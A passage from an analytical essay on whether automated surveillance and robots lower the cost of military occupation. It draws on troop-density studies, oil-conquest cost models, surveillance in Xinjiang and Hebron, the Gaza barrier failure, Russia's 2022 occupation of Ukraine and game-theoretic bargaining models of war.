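The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) reports that Quinlivan applied the rule to Iraq before the 2003 invasion and calculated that a population of 25 million would require 500,000 foreign troops. General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, told Congress that several hundred thousand would be needed. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, thought it illogical that holding the country should take as many troops as winning the war. In the terms used here, he was assuming that a small fighting loss meant a small occupation loss.

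Because soldiers rotate home between tours, an occupation requires an army several times larger than the force deployed. Quinlivan calculates that if a fifth of an army is deployed at any time on six-month tours, each soldier gets two years at home between tours. Keeping 500,000 troops in Iraq on that schedule would take an army of 2.5 million. With a third deployed, an army of 1.5 million would be enough, but soldiers would get only a year at home. Machines need repairs and spares but don't have to be rotated home, so one machine that does a soldier's job on patrol could save the cost of several soldiers.

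The evidence for the number 20 is thin. Quinlivan called his cases suggestive and did not claim they proved anything, and he considered a force of the right size necessary for success but not sufficient. McGrath's *Troop Density* studied seven operations and, according to its foreword, found questionable assumptions behind the standard figure. A U.S. Army article points out that the two studies together covered only 15 cases. It also reports that McGrath suggested 4.1 soldiers per 1,000 residents for police duties alone, based on police numbers in large American cities.

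Larger samples partly support the rule. Royce Kneece of IDA, an American defence research institute, tested it on more than 40 insurgencies since the Second World War. One regression on historical campaigns gives an even chance of success at 16 troops per 1,000 people and a 75 percent chance at 40. More troops improve the odds, but 20 per 1,000 is not a threshold. At the peak of the American surge in Iraq, the total reached about 20 per 1,000 only if Iraqi forces are included.

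The Dupuy Institute found that outcomes in 83 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations closely followed the number of troops per insurgent, the measure Quinlivan had rejected. Governments and occupiers with more than ten troops for each insurgent nearly always won. On this view, the cost of holding a country depends more on how many people take up arms than on how many live there.

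*Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that foreign forces relying on coercion need more troops for a given population than those trying to win it over. If so, Liberman's ruthless occupier may need a large garrison where it has no collaborating government like Vichy to work through. India's harsh campaign in Punjab also took a large force, 115,000 men for 20 million people. Machines might matter most for coercive occupations, because those seem to need the most troops.

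### Why rich countries don't seize oilfields

Brooks's argument does not apply to oil, because a few thousand foreign technicians can pump a field without the help of a skilled local population that might flee or stop innovating. Yet the strongest states have not seized the wells of the Gulf's small oil producers. In *Crude Calculations*, Coe and Markowitz (2021) try to explain this with the opportunity cost of conquest, meaning what the people and equipment used to take and hold territory would otherwise have produced.

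As a country becomes more productive, better equipment and organisation let it take the same territory with fewer soldiers and machines. But each soldier or machine could also have produced more at home, so using it for conquest costs more. Whether rich countries find conquest profitable depends on which effect is larger.

Coe and Markowitz compare the United States with Iraq as potential conquerors of the Gulf's oil and gas. Neither has carried out such a conquest, so they use wars the two countries did fight to put bounds on its cost. For the United States they use the Iraq War, in which a short invasion led to a long occupation of an oil state. For Iraq they use its eight-year war with Iran. This is a demanding standard, since Iraq overran Kuwait in about two days. If conquest would be profitable even at the cost of the war with Iran, it should also be profitable when the fighting is easier.

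If the oil is worth 1 to either country, occupying the Persian Gulf oilfields would cost the United States more than 2 and Iraq about 0.75. The United States would use at least a fifth as many assets as Iraq, but the opportunity cost of each would be at least seven times as high. Even at both minimums, the total cost to the United States would be 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 times the cost to Iraq.

Iraq profits only if it keeps the oil, and in 1991 an American-led coalition drove it out of Kuwait. If Iraq has to pay the 0.75 whether it succeeds or not, it needs better than a 75 percent chance of holding the fields. The comparison also treats a conquest of the Gulf as a larger version of wars fought in populous countries, but many of the region's fields lie in thinly settled desert. An invader that left the cities alone and could guard the wells, pipelines and ports might pay much less than the Iraq War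 suggests.

### How far American costs would have to fall

If its total war loss is above 2, the United States would suffer a net loss of more than 1 even if it were certain to win. It would rather have none of the oil than fight for all of it, so it cannot credibly threaten the Gulf states with conquest. If automation cut the total loss to 1, a certain victory would only break even, and the threat would still not be credible. American costs must therefore fall by more than half before automation changes the bargain.

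After that, each further saving raises the value of victory by the same amount. At a cost of 0.7, a certain victory is worth 0.3 to the United States, and the Gulf states would have to take seriously a demand for 30 percent of the oil's value. In the invented case, cheaper occupation raised the stronger state's minimum demand from the start. But where occupation costs far more than the prize is worth, those costs may fall substantially for years before a small further saving begins to change the terms.

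How hard it is to reach that point depends on how the total cost divides between fighting and occupation. If the total is exactly 2 and occupation accounts for three quarters of it, the cost of occupation must fall by two thirds for the United States to break even. A tenfold fall, like the one in the invented case, would reduce the total to 0.65 and leave a profit of 0.35. But if fighting accounts for half the total, the United States would only break even if occupation cost nothing. In Iraq, the occupation share was probably large, because Baghdad fell within weeks and American troops stayed until 2011.

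Breaking even would not make conquest attractive either, because the United States can buy oil without provoking rival coalitions or frightening its other suppliers. Lower occupation costs would matter most to a state that feared losing access to the market or wanted to deny the oil to someone else.

### A robot could also work at home

The logic of *Crude Calculations* can still apply when occupation is automated, because a robot that guards a pipeline could have worked in a warehouse, and a chip used to watch a foreign city could have served paying customers. If the same technology makes machines better at control and more valuable at home, the occupier needs fewer of them but gives up more by using each one.

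Suppose the American cost starts at 2, and that machines improve fighting and occupation equally. The new cost is 2 times the factor by which each asset's value at home rises, divided by the factor by which the territory each asset can hold increases.

| Improvement at taking and holding territory | Rise in value at home | New bill |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | Twofold | 2 |
| Twofold | Fourfold | 4 |
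| Fourfold | Twofold | 1 |
| Tenfold | Twofold | 0.4 |

Automation makes conquest profitable only if it improves control more than twice as much as it raises the value of the same assets elsewhere. A technology that mainly transforms civilian industry would make conquest less attractive to rich countries, even if their armies also got much better. This is a reason to doubt that progress in AI must revive conquest.

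Still, robots could avoid this problem because factories can make more of them. A rich country's soldiers are expensive largely because workers are limited in number and could earn good wages at home. Once the supply of robots catches up with demand, each one costs roughly what it takes to build and run, however much wealth robots produce in total. An army can then order another 100,000 without taking any from civilian warehouses. But as long as chips or electricity are scarce, every robot the army takes is one that someone else can't use, so robots are expensive for the same reason soldiers are.

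A government that has already paid for a surveillance program to police its own citizens can copy it for use in a conquered province at almost no cost and keep using the original at home. It must still pay for cameras, computing power and people to make arrests. The program may also work badly on people whose language and habits it has not been used on before, so the first foreign occupation could cost far more than the program's use at home suggests.

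Traded machines would also change which countries find conquest profitable. Iraq's advantage over the United States came from the low opportunity cost of its soldiers and other assets. A robot sold on the world market costs both countries about the same, because either could resell it at the same price. If machines did nearly all the work of an occupation, a rich country would no longer face a sevenfold cost penalty for each asset it used. If it also kept the best machines from its rivals, it could conquer more cheaply than they could.

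## Xinjiang, the West Bank and Gaza: how much of control machines have taken over

In the invented case, machines cut the occupation loss tenfold by replacing nearly all of an occupier's soldiers, officials and unwilling workers. Xinjiang, the West Bank and the border of Gaza give some idea of how much of this work governments have automated so far. In Xinjiang, a region in China's far west, the government distrusts the Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims and faces many of the tasks an occupier would. But Xinjiang is not a foreign occupation, and China had run it for decades, with its own police and population registers, before building the surveillance system there.

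| Task | What machines do now | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying people | Match faces, phones and identity cards to a database | Registering people and sorting out wrong matches |
| Watching movement | Log journeys and send alerts | Stopping the traveller |
| Predicting resistance | Flag people whose records look suspicious | Deciding what a flag means |
| Arresting | Help to find the suspect | Almost everything else |
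| Guarding | Detect intruders and aim remote weapons | Deciding to fire, making repairs, sending help |
| Administering | Keep registers and process payments | Settling disputes and dealing with local leaders |
| Getting people to work | Record attendance and output, replace some workers | Managing, paying or forcing the rest |

Machines have taken over more of the work of identifying people, watching movement and predicting resistance than of any other part of control. These tasks produce information that someone then has to act on. Better information can save labour by helping officers find the right house, but it can also add to their work if it leaves them with more houses to visit.

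### How the Xinjiang police platform works

The main police data system in Xinjiang is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Police and other officials exchange information with it through a mobile app. Human Rights Watch (2019) obtained a copy of this app in early 2018 and reverse engineered it over the following year, while investigating a crackdown that, by its count, affected 13 million Turkic Muslims.

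The platform gathers data about individuals and flags those it rates as potentially threatening. Officials then follow up and, according to Human Rights Watch, detain some of these people and send them to political education camps. The software does the searching that would otherwise take a large staff of clerks and informers. The code shows what kinds of people and behaviour the system targets, but not how many of the people it flags would ever have resisted the state.

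*Preventative Policing as Community Detention in Northwest China* describes a detention in which a machine did only part of the work. In May 2017 police in Ürümchi, the regional capital, detained an ethnic Kazakh woman after a scan of her phone showed contact with a Uyghur woman in Kazakhstan. Her interrogators were under orders to catch "returning terrorists", and she phoned the other woman to please them. The scan found the contact, but police still had to hold the suspect, question her and get her to make the call.

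China's national police network works similarly. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) describes how the system automatically alerts local police when a blacklisted petitioner, someone known for taking complaints to higher authorities, books a ticket to Beijing. The police then send officers to stop the journey.

### More machines and more police

Police recruitment in Xinjiang rose greatly as surveillance grew, though we would expect it to fall if machines had replaced officers. The Jamestown Foundation's *Xinjiang's Rapidly Evolving Security State* reports that after deadly riots in 2009, the government recruited nearly 90,000 new police officers and raised the public security budget by 356 percent.

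Most of the later recruits were assistants for small neighbourhood posts called convenience police stations. The Jamestown Foundation found that 95 percent of the security jobs advertised in one recruitment drive were for assistant police, and that the region was setting up about 7,500 of these stations. The advertisements came to about 12 assistants per station, or 90,000 in all. The official quota was 6 to 30 per station, so full staffing would take 45,000 to 225,000 assistants.

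These assistants have little training and, in theory, no power to enforce the law. They work under a smaller number of better trained and equipped officers. *Securitizing Xinjiang* (Zenz and Leibold 2019) uses recruitment documents to show that these once badly paid jobs came to offer high salaries with low educational requirements. Many went to members of ethnic minorities. Hiring them therefore puts guards on the street and also gives local people a reason to side with the state. Cameras can do some of the guards' work, but they don't give local people that reason.

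The Uyghur Human Rights Project (2023) cites a conservative estimate of 478 police and security staff per 100,000 people in Xinjiang in 2017, compared with 212 in China as a whole. That is 4.8 per 1,000 inhabitants, far below the 20 per 1,000 in Quinlivan's rule of thumb. But the estimate leaves out the paramilitary People's Armed Police, the forces of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps (a state organisation with its own police), and the many ordinary officials who help with policing. The low figure therefore does not show that technology allowed China to hold the region with a quarter of the usual force. *The architecture of repression* (Xu, Leibold and Impiombato, 2021) describes some of the work done by people, including a system that divides neighbourhoods into grids and another that makes groups of ten households responsible for joint defence.

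The figures show that China added machines to a growing police force, but they don't rule out savings from the machines. The government wanted much closer control than before, and without cameras and databases it might have needed several times as many officers. When control becomes cheaper, a government may buy so much more of it that its total spending rises. China also spent more because it feared more violence, and the recruitment figures cannot separate the effect of that fear from the effect of cheaper control.

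### Whether face recognition prevents unrest

Evidence from the rest of China gives a better idea of what the machines do by themselves. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matches 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with police purchases of face-recognition technology in Chinese prefectures, the level of government below a province. Some of the contracts were huge, including one from a police department in Heilongjiang for a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

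Police bought more of the technology in the quarter after an outbreak of unrest. A simple comparison is therefore misleading, because the places with the most face recognition also have the most unrest. Beraja and his co-authors instead used the weather, which police can't control and which affects whether people in a prefecture come out when others are protesting elsewhere in China. This let them test whether the same weather, favourable to protest, produced less unrest where the police had already bought more face recognition.

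Favourable weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest in a prefecture whose stock of police face recognition was one standard deviation larger (a measure of the typical spread between places). Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, Beraja and colleagues report that the effect was reduced by about half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference. Neither did face-recognition systems that banks, hospitals and schools had bought, which counts against the idea that modern, well-run local governments just have less unrest.

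The reduction of a quarter is uncertain, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a reduction of about a half. Protests fell by about a third, but the effect on public demands was close to zero. The main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 percent of police AI contracts in Xinjiang, so the results describe ordinary Chinese cities much better than they describe the region that most resembles an occupation. The paper does not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

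The study also has the most direct evidence on whether machines replace police. Prefectures that bought more face recognition hired fewer officers the following year, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. An increase of one standard deviation in face recognition was associated with about six fewer hires, a tenth of the roughly 59 officers the average prefecture hired each year. The result is only borderline significant, and it covers only new hires, so the total force would shrink much more slowly.

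### From public spending to arrests

Governments control people partly by giving them benefits, as the Soviet Union did by subsidizing Eastern Europe. Surveillance could lower the occupation loss by making such benefits unnecessary, even if it didn't reduce spending on police.

Xu's theory explains why a dictator might make this change. A few radicals are the main threat because they organise protests. The government can't arrest them all because it doesn't know who they are, so it spends on welfare and other public goods to keep moderates from joining them. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, the government can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

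Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, China's national police information system. The first phase linked population databases to identity checks in places such as hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. About 40 prefectures had finished it by 2005 and about 280 had not. Xu compared changes in security spending between 1994 and 2007 in the two groups' counties and found that it rose 11.6 percent more where the system was complete. A second method, which allows for the possibility that counties with more repression adopted surveillance sooner, gives 3.6 percent. Xu treats these as the upper and lower limits of the true effect.

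The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts. Police in a pilot county took about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than police elsewhere, which nearly doubled the average of 0.13. The result holds without Xinjiang, Tibet and Beijing, where arrests are unusually common. By 2017 the pilot counties no longer held more prisoners than the others. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that dissidents may have learned to hide, but the data are not enough to tell which.

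The public spending figures matter most for the occupation loss. Counties with the completed system changed their yearly spending, relative to counties without it, as follows.

| Type of spending | Change, in millions of yuan |
|---|---|
| Public security | +28.8 |
| Welfare | −30.7 |
| Agriculture | −9.9 |
| Education | −4.3 (too uncertain to tell from zero) |

Altogether, the cuts are about 60 percent larger than the rise in security spending, or about 40 percent larger if education is excluded. Public spending in these counties still grew, but more slowly than elsewhere. The camera counties also fell behind others by 2.4 percent in hospital beds and 4.7 percent in grain production.

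If these effects are real, surveillance made the police more expensive but control as a whole cheaper. That is consistent with the recruitment figures from Xinjiang, where police budgets rose sharply, and the main saving may not show up in the number of police officers. But the effects could have another cause, because the ministry rewarded the 40 prefectures for excellent work in completing the system, and efficient police departments may differ from others in ways the comparison doesn't capture.

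Xu also limits the theory to stable dictatorships that do not depend on oil or similar income. A conqueror in the first years of an occupation doesn't have a stable regime, and the disputed territory in the invented case is an oil region. An occupier there could afford to buy off particular groups, and it might face armed fighters who had organised before the surveillance began.

### A checkpoint in Hebron

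Israel has held the West Bank under military occupation since 1967. In Hebron, one of its largest cities, the Israeli army directly controls a sector called H2. About 33,000 Palestinians and 800 Israeli settlers live there, according to The New Arab's *Israel using AI facial recognition, CCTV to 'entrench apartheid'*.

Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* describes one of the crossings, Checkpoint 56, which has two turnstiles and at least 24 cameras outside. Witnesses told Amnesty they first encountered a face-recognition system called Red Wolf there in 2022. Amnesty finds strong evidence that Red Wolf connects to Wolf Pack, a database of Palestinians that lists where they live, who their relatives are and whether Israel wants to question them. Soldiers can look up the same records on their phones through an app called Blue Wolf.

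At the turnstile, a camera scans each person's face, and a green, yellow or red signal shows soldiers whether to let the person through, question them or arrest them, according to a news report republished by Infinity Compliance. The Morning Star reports that the system automatically enrols any new face and refuses passage to anyone without an entry in the database. Soldiers have helped fill the database by registering Palestinians with Blue Wolf, and commanders reportedly gave prizes to the battalions that registered the most.

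Amnesty considers the system part of a regime of apartheid and points out that Palestinians are the only residents of H2 who have to use these checkpoints. The Israeli military told The Times of Israel that it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations". According to CPO Magazine, Israel says the checkpoints in Hebron are needed because of repeated attacks and stone-throwing. Neither side has published figures showing whether face recognition reduced attacks or the number of soldiers.

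Whoever is right, Red Wolf automates only recognition. A soldier no longer has to know the faces or compare them with a list, which should make each check faster and may allow a less experienced soldier to do it. But soldiers still question and arrest people, and they would have to guard the post even if the software did everything else. The registration drive also suggests that control would be harder to automate after a new conquest. China and Israel had governed these populations for decades, whereas a new conqueror would have to build the database from nothing unless it captured the local one intact.

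The checkpoint also affects output. Palestinians in H2 have to pass through it to reach work, schools and hospitals, and even those the soldiers let through can wait a long time. An occupier that wants a share of what people produce loses some of it when they are queuing instead of working. Tighter control can therefore reduce the part of the occupation loss that comes from resistance while raising the part that comes from lost output.

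An army that rents its surveillance system from a foreign company can also lose part of it if the company withdraws service. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Microsoft investigated, and in September it cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, because the company's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. An army that loses service this way can move its data elsewhere or build its own servers, but it has to pay to do so.

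### The barrier around Gaza

Israel withdrew its soldiers and settlers from Gaza in 2005 and came to rely on a barrier to contain the territory. By the end of 2021 the barrier combined a fence and an underground wall with cameras, radar and machine guns that soldiers could fire by remote control. It was one of the most ambitious attempts to guard a hostile border with few troops.

On 7 October 2023 Hamas launched thousands of rockets and used small drones to drop explosives on observation towers, communications masts and remote-controlled guns. Fighters then blew or bulldozed holes in the fence and overran bases behind it, including one where soldiers monitored the cameras. They killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages.

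The attackers overran the border without having to defeat soldiers at every point along it. They disabled the equipment commanders used to monitor it, and too few troops were nearby to take its place. In the preceding months, the sensors had picked up Hamas fighters training near the fence, and soldiers at the screens had reported it, but their superiors discounted the reports. The disaster therefore came from human judgment, fragile machines, and the decision to keep few troops in reserve, a saving in manpower that the barrier had made possible.

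Rare failures like this can cancel much of the saving from an automated guard. Suppose that remote sensors and guns in the invented oil region cut the yearly cost of the garrison from 0.12 to 0.04, but that the system has a 2 percent chance each year of a collapse that costs two years' income. The expected cost of a collapse is 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 a year, which cancels half of the saving of 0.08. A 4 percent chance would cancel all of it. The owner may not know which probability is closer to the truth until the system fails.

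### Robots that take ground and robots that hold it

Drones and ground robots have become much better at fighting. In July 2025 a Ukrainian unit, the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade, said it had taken a Russian position in the Kharkiv region and captured the surviving defenders using only drones and ground robots, which human operators controlled remotely. If such attacks become routine, attackers will lose fewer soldiers, which mainly lowers the fighting loss, w.

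Holding a town with machines is harder than capturing a trench with them. Soldiers in a trench may surrender to a robot because it will otherwise kill them, and its operators do not have to worry about who else is there. Police looking for one suspect in a block of flats have to find the right person, take them away alive and leave the neighbours willing to go to work the next day. A machine that can only watch or kill does little of this. Its owner may still be tempted to rely on killing, and then the population suffers the extra loss, L, from the invented case.

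Drones could still save an occupier some labour at remote oilfields like those in the Gulf's deserts, where an intruder is easy to recognise and few bystanders are at risk.

### How far the occupation loss has fallen

None of this evidence directly measures the occupation loss, o. A rough estimate can start from the invented case, where o is 0.30 (0.12 for garrisons, 0.06 for officials and 0.12 for lost output).

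The low estimate is that automation has saved nothing, since Xinjiang hired more police, Hebron kept its soldiers, and the Gaza barrier failed at enormous cost. For the high estimate, suppose garrison costs fall by a quarter, in line with the effect of face recognition on unrest in China. This saves 0.03, which is generous because police hiring fell by only a tenth. Suppose also that half of the lost output comes from strikes and sabotage, and that these fall by a quarter too, which saves another 0.015. Cutting the cost of officials by a tenth, which is a guess, saves 0.006.

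The total saving is 0.051, so o falls from 0.30 to about 0.25. A reasonable range for the reduction so far is therefore zero to about a sixth. With fighting costs unchanged, the high estimate moves the bargaining range from 0.36–0.76 to about 0.39–0.74. The old treaty, which gives A 0.45, is still well inside that range. A could credibly threaten war over that treaty only if o fell by half, to 0.15. Even if face recognition reduced unrest by half, the largest reduction consistent with the Chinese data, o would fall by only about a third in the same calculation.

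The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It applies results from Chinese cities at peace to a conquered population, which would probably resist more and which the occupier would know less about. It also leaves out any saving on welfare and other favours, which, judging by Xu's figures, could be larger than the saving on police. The data on unrest end in 2020 and the data on political prisoners end in 2017, before AI systems could cheaply translate and summarise millions of intercepted conversations. An occupier with today's software might be better at finding its opponents than these data suggest, but it would still need people to arrest them.

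## Russia in Ukraine: war begun on a wrong estimate of the cost of control

A state decides on war according to what it expects an occupation to cost, and that estimate can be badly wrong. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its planners thought they could take Kyiv in three days and then keep order with the help of a small minority of Ukrainians. Their estimate relied on agents, opinion surveys and the example of Crimea, which Russia had seized almost without resistance in 2014. Machines had little to do with the error, but underestimating the cost of control makes an attack look attractive whatever the reason for the mistake, so the invasion is some guide to what a government might do if it overrated its machines.

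Much of the public evidence about the plan comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022), in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine*, reconstruct it from captured orders and from data that Ukraine's General Staff gave them. Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds (2023), in *Preliminary Lessons from Russia’s Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War*, use captured documents and interviews with Ukrainian officials to describe Russia's agents and the occupation. Both studies depend heavily on the Ukrainian side, and Zabrodskyi and colleagues describe theirs as testimony rather than scholarship. The studies are better evidence of what Russia ordered than of what its leaders privately believed.

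### What Russia expected

In July 2021 the FSB, Russia's security service, expanded its Ukraine team from about two dozen people to more than 200 and told them to plan an occupation. In its surveys, Ukrainians appeared politically apathetic, distrustful of their leaders and worried mainly about the economy. The planners concluded that once Ukraine's leaders were gone, Russia could manage most of the population by controlling heating, electricity and money.

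According to Zabrodskyi and colleagues, Russia planned to defeat organised resistance within ten days and annex Ukraine by August. The opening missile strikes were to spare power stations and railways because the occupiers would need them. Special forces would kill or capture the government while other troops seized parliament. Pro-Russian members of parliament would then form a "Movement for Peace" and ban resistance, and regions that disobeyed would lose electricity, water and funds. Russia's helpers had rented apartments in Kyiv for the special forces.

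The FSB did not expect most Ukrainians to welcome it. From its experience in Chechnya, it assumed that it needed 8 percent of the population to collaborate, willingly or under coercion. Watling and colleagues report that Ukrainian intelligence later judged this estimate broadly correct for the areas Russia occupied. The planners' mistake was to think that the army would quickly put them in a position to find those collaborators.

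Russian planners thought that Ukraine could raise only 40,000 extra troops, and they ordered units to drive down the roads in columns and bypass any resistance. A very small group wrote the plan in secret, and even deputy heads of branches in the Russian General Staff learned of it only days before the invasion. Zabrodskyi and his co-authors found no sign that anyone had asked what would happen if a key assumption was wrong, and there was no fallback plan.

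### Too few troops to hold the country

Nine days before the invasion, *The Plot to Destroy Ukraine* (Watling and Reynolds 2022) put the Russian force on the border at 147,000 troops. Ukraine had roughly 40 million people, so at the usual ratio of 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, an occupation would have needed 800,000. Russia had assembled 3.7 per 1,000, slightly less than the 4.1 that McGrath suggested for police duties alone.

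This comparison is a little unfair to the planners, who meant to occupy Kyiv, the southern coast and the land east of the Dnipro river, and to cut off the west instead of garrisoning it. If that left half the population to control, the rule of thumb would still require 400,000 security personnel. The national guard, Rosgvardia, would supply riot police and other units, but the planners counted on Ukrainians to do much of the work of occupation. Eight percent of Ukraine's 40 million people is 3.2 million, more than 20 times the invasion force. Germany had relied on the Vichy government in a similar way, but only after defeating the French army.

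Many of Russia's agents in Ukraine did not know they were working for Russia. They took instructions from a senior Ukrainian official, or sold information to one. Watling and his co-authors give the hypothetical example of a policeman who sees little harm in selling information until he realises that it may guide Russian tanks into his city. As the invasion stalled, agents broke contact or waited to see who would win. Russia could not learn from peacetime surveys and payments how people would behave once an attack had changed what they stood to lose.

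Where Russian troops arrived quickly, the plan worked better. At the Chornobyl nuclear plant, the head of security advised the guards to surrender, and Russia captured the site within two hours. In much of the south, Russia took control without popular support. Zabrodskyi and his co-authors think the whole plan could have succeeded if the army had carried it out competently. They consider the FSB's misreading of Ukrainian society much less important than the failure to prepare for being wrong.

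*Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine*, from CSIS, an American think tank, similarly blames poor planning, logistics and readiness. But these problems came partly from Russia's underestimate of the cost of control, because planners who expect little resistance have less reason to bring enough infantry, fuel and ammunition for a long war. Underestimating the occupation loss, o, therefore also increased Russia's fighting loss, w.

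### How Russia controlled the areas it took

In each occupied region, an FSB officer led a group that directed the security forces. The group began by seizing health, housing, school, tax, police and election records, along with the files of utilities and insurers. Russia had already stolen Ukrainian car insurance data in a cyberattack in January 2022. Because it captured the records of the government it was replacing, Russia did not have to build a population register from scratch.

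Soldiers then went from house to house, checking who lived there and searching for uniforms, medals and photographs that linked residents to the Ukrainian state. Anyone with such links could face "filtration", or detention and questioning. The first interrogation usually followed a standard list of questions. The second was more specific, and interrogators sometimes used torture. In a third, they compared the detainee's answers with other people's files. The FSB often released people only if they agreed to report to it regularly. Because the FSB had moved some detainees far from home, resistance groups could not tell whether those who came back had become informers.

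Russian forces jammed Ukrainian television and radio and connected local phone and internet lines to Russian networks, where they could monitor the traffic. Local garrisons kept many of their interrogation records on paper or on separate laptops. At the regional level, officers entered files into Spectrum, an FSB system that also draws on tax, court, police and phone data. An officer elsewhere could then open a person's file without waiting for the papers. But, as in Xinjiang and Hebron, people still had to search houses and question suspects.

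Russia found collaborators, but most had little power. Most of the 800 Russian agents whom Ukraine identified in the occupied part of the Kharkiv region were junior local officials, some of them in the forestry department. Fewer than 100 local police officers collaborated. The collaborators told the FSB where to find records and reported colleagues who only pretended to cooperate, such as a head teacher who accepted the new Russian curriculum but did not teach it.

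Russia also relied heavily on violence to control occupied areas. Security forces beat mayors and tortured officials' relatives to make the officials obey. After acts of resistance, they detained apparently random residents, so that anyone planning another attack had to fear for their neighbours. In some towns people stopped going out except for essentials, and businesses collapsed. This reduced what Russia could extract, but it also left people dependent on the occupation authorities for food and services, and Russia could use that dependence to force more of them to cooperate.

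Peaceful protests had no effect, and saboteurs were often captured. The resistance helped Ukraine more by providing intelligence. Residents reported the positions of Russian headquarters and supplies, which Ukrainian forces then hit with artillery and long-range weapons. While a war continues, a hostile population can therefore increase the occupier's losses at the front as well as the cost of garrisons.

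RUSI's evidence on the occupation ends in February 2023. Russia had declared four more Ukrainian regions annexed in September 2022, and it later put growing pressure on residents to take Russian passports. In March 2025 Vladimir Putin ordered Ukrainians without legal status in Russia to obtain it or leave by 10 September. Russian law counts the annexed regions as part of Russia, so the order applied there too. A passport requirement gives the occupier another register of the population and another thing it can threaten to withhold.

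These methods show how Russia kept control, but not what share of the territory's value the occupation used up. Some of the cost would not appear in an occupation budget. For example, Russia held special forces back from reconnaissance to help run captured cities. When the army failed to take most of those cities, the special forces were in the wrong place to do either reconnaissance or administration.

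### When both sides expect to win

Overconfidence can cause war even when a bargaining range exists. Fearon gives the example of Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought his country's chances were about even. Their estimated chances of winning added up to nearly 1.5, although the true probabilities can only add up to 1. Japan knew more than Russia did about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about how good its forces were.

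Let the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to 1 + e. In Fearon's version of the model, each side wants at least its estimated chance of winning minus its cost of fighting. Together they want

1 + e − (cA + cB)

If the smallest shares the two sides will accept add up to more than 1, no division can satisfy both. That happens when their combined error, e, is larger than cA + cB, the width of the bargaining range. When the range is 0.40 wide, an acceptable division exists as long as the combined error is no more than 0.40. If the range narrows to 0.13, no such division exists when each side overrates its chances by 0.07, because the combined error is then 0.14.

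Powell's version allows a slightly larger error, because a state that overrates its chance of winning also expects to bear more of the damage. A deal remains possible up to an error of d/(1 − d), which is 0.67 when d is 0.40 and 0.15 when d is 0.13. Suppose that in the oil region A correctly puts its chance of winning at 0.6, but B also puts its own chance at 0.6. Before automation, each wants at least 0.36 of the income, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. After both automate, each wants at least 0.522. These demands add up to 1.044, more than the whole income, so the two states go to war, though they could have divided the region if B had estimated its chance correctly.

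A state can also misjudge the cost of control. If A believes that ruling the region would cost it 0.03 when it would really cost 0.30, it values war at 0.522 instead of the true 0.36. It may then attack to escape a treaty that gives it 0.45, and on average it will be 0.09 a year worse off.

Fearon argues that two rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a rational disagreement must come from private information. Disagreements that come from nationalist feeling, or from analysts struggling with a complicated problem, may still cause a war, but the explanation is then not a rationalist one. Russia's error seems to have come largely from planners who did not test their assumptions. When the bargaining range is narrower, a smaller error can lead to war, whether or not the error is rational.

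### A demand made without knowing the other side's cost

War can also happen when both sides agree about who would win. In Fearon's game, A makes a demand that B must either accept or fight. War can occur if A knows its own cost of war, cA, but not B's. Suppose B's cost is equally likely to be any value from 0 to C.

If A demands a share x, B will fight when its cost is less than x − p. Call this difference y. The chance of war is then y/C. A gets p + y if B accepts and p − cA if B fights, so its average payoff is

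p + y(1 − y/C) − cA(y/C)

A larger y gives A more if B accepts but makes B less likely to accept. The payoff is highest when y = (C − cA)/2, and dividing by C gives the risk of war:

½(1 − cA/C)

If cA is larger than C, A demands only p and there is no war. The table shows what happens when the costs of either side, or both, fall to a quarter of their starting level. The average width of the bargaining range is A's cost plus B's average cost.

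| Change | A's cost | B's highest possible cost | Average width | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Only A's cost falls | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 44% |
| Only B's costs fall | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0% |
| Both fall | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 25% |

The narrowest range, 0.10, is no more dangerous than the widest. When only A's cost falls, A has less to lose if B refuses, so it risks a larger demand. When both sides' costs fall, A has less to lose but also less to gain by demanding more, and the two effects cancel out. When only B's costs fall, A can gain too little from a larger demand to justify the risk.

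Automated control would mostly reduce the conqueror's costs. If A's chance of winning is 0.6, cutting its occupation loss by 0.25 lowers its expected cost of war by 0.15, enough to move from the first row of the table to the second. So machines that help only the state making the demands are the most worrying case here.

### What Ukrainians knew and Russia did not

In Fearon's game, A knows its own costs but is unsure of B's. In 2022 Russia misjudged one of its own costs, the cost of controlling Ukraine. Ukrainians could judge that cost better because they knew how ready they were to resist. Watling and Reynolds wrote before the invasion that Ukrainians would fight, and they report that the British foreign secretary made the same point in Moscow on 10 February.

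Such warnings are easy to dismiss because a country that planned to give in would say the same thing. Fearon shows that statements that cost nothing to make generally change neither A's demand nor the risk of war in his game. A warning is more believable when the country backs it with something expensive, such as mobilising its army. But Watling and Reynolds thought a long Ukrainian mobilisation would let Russia wreck Ukraine's economy without invading.

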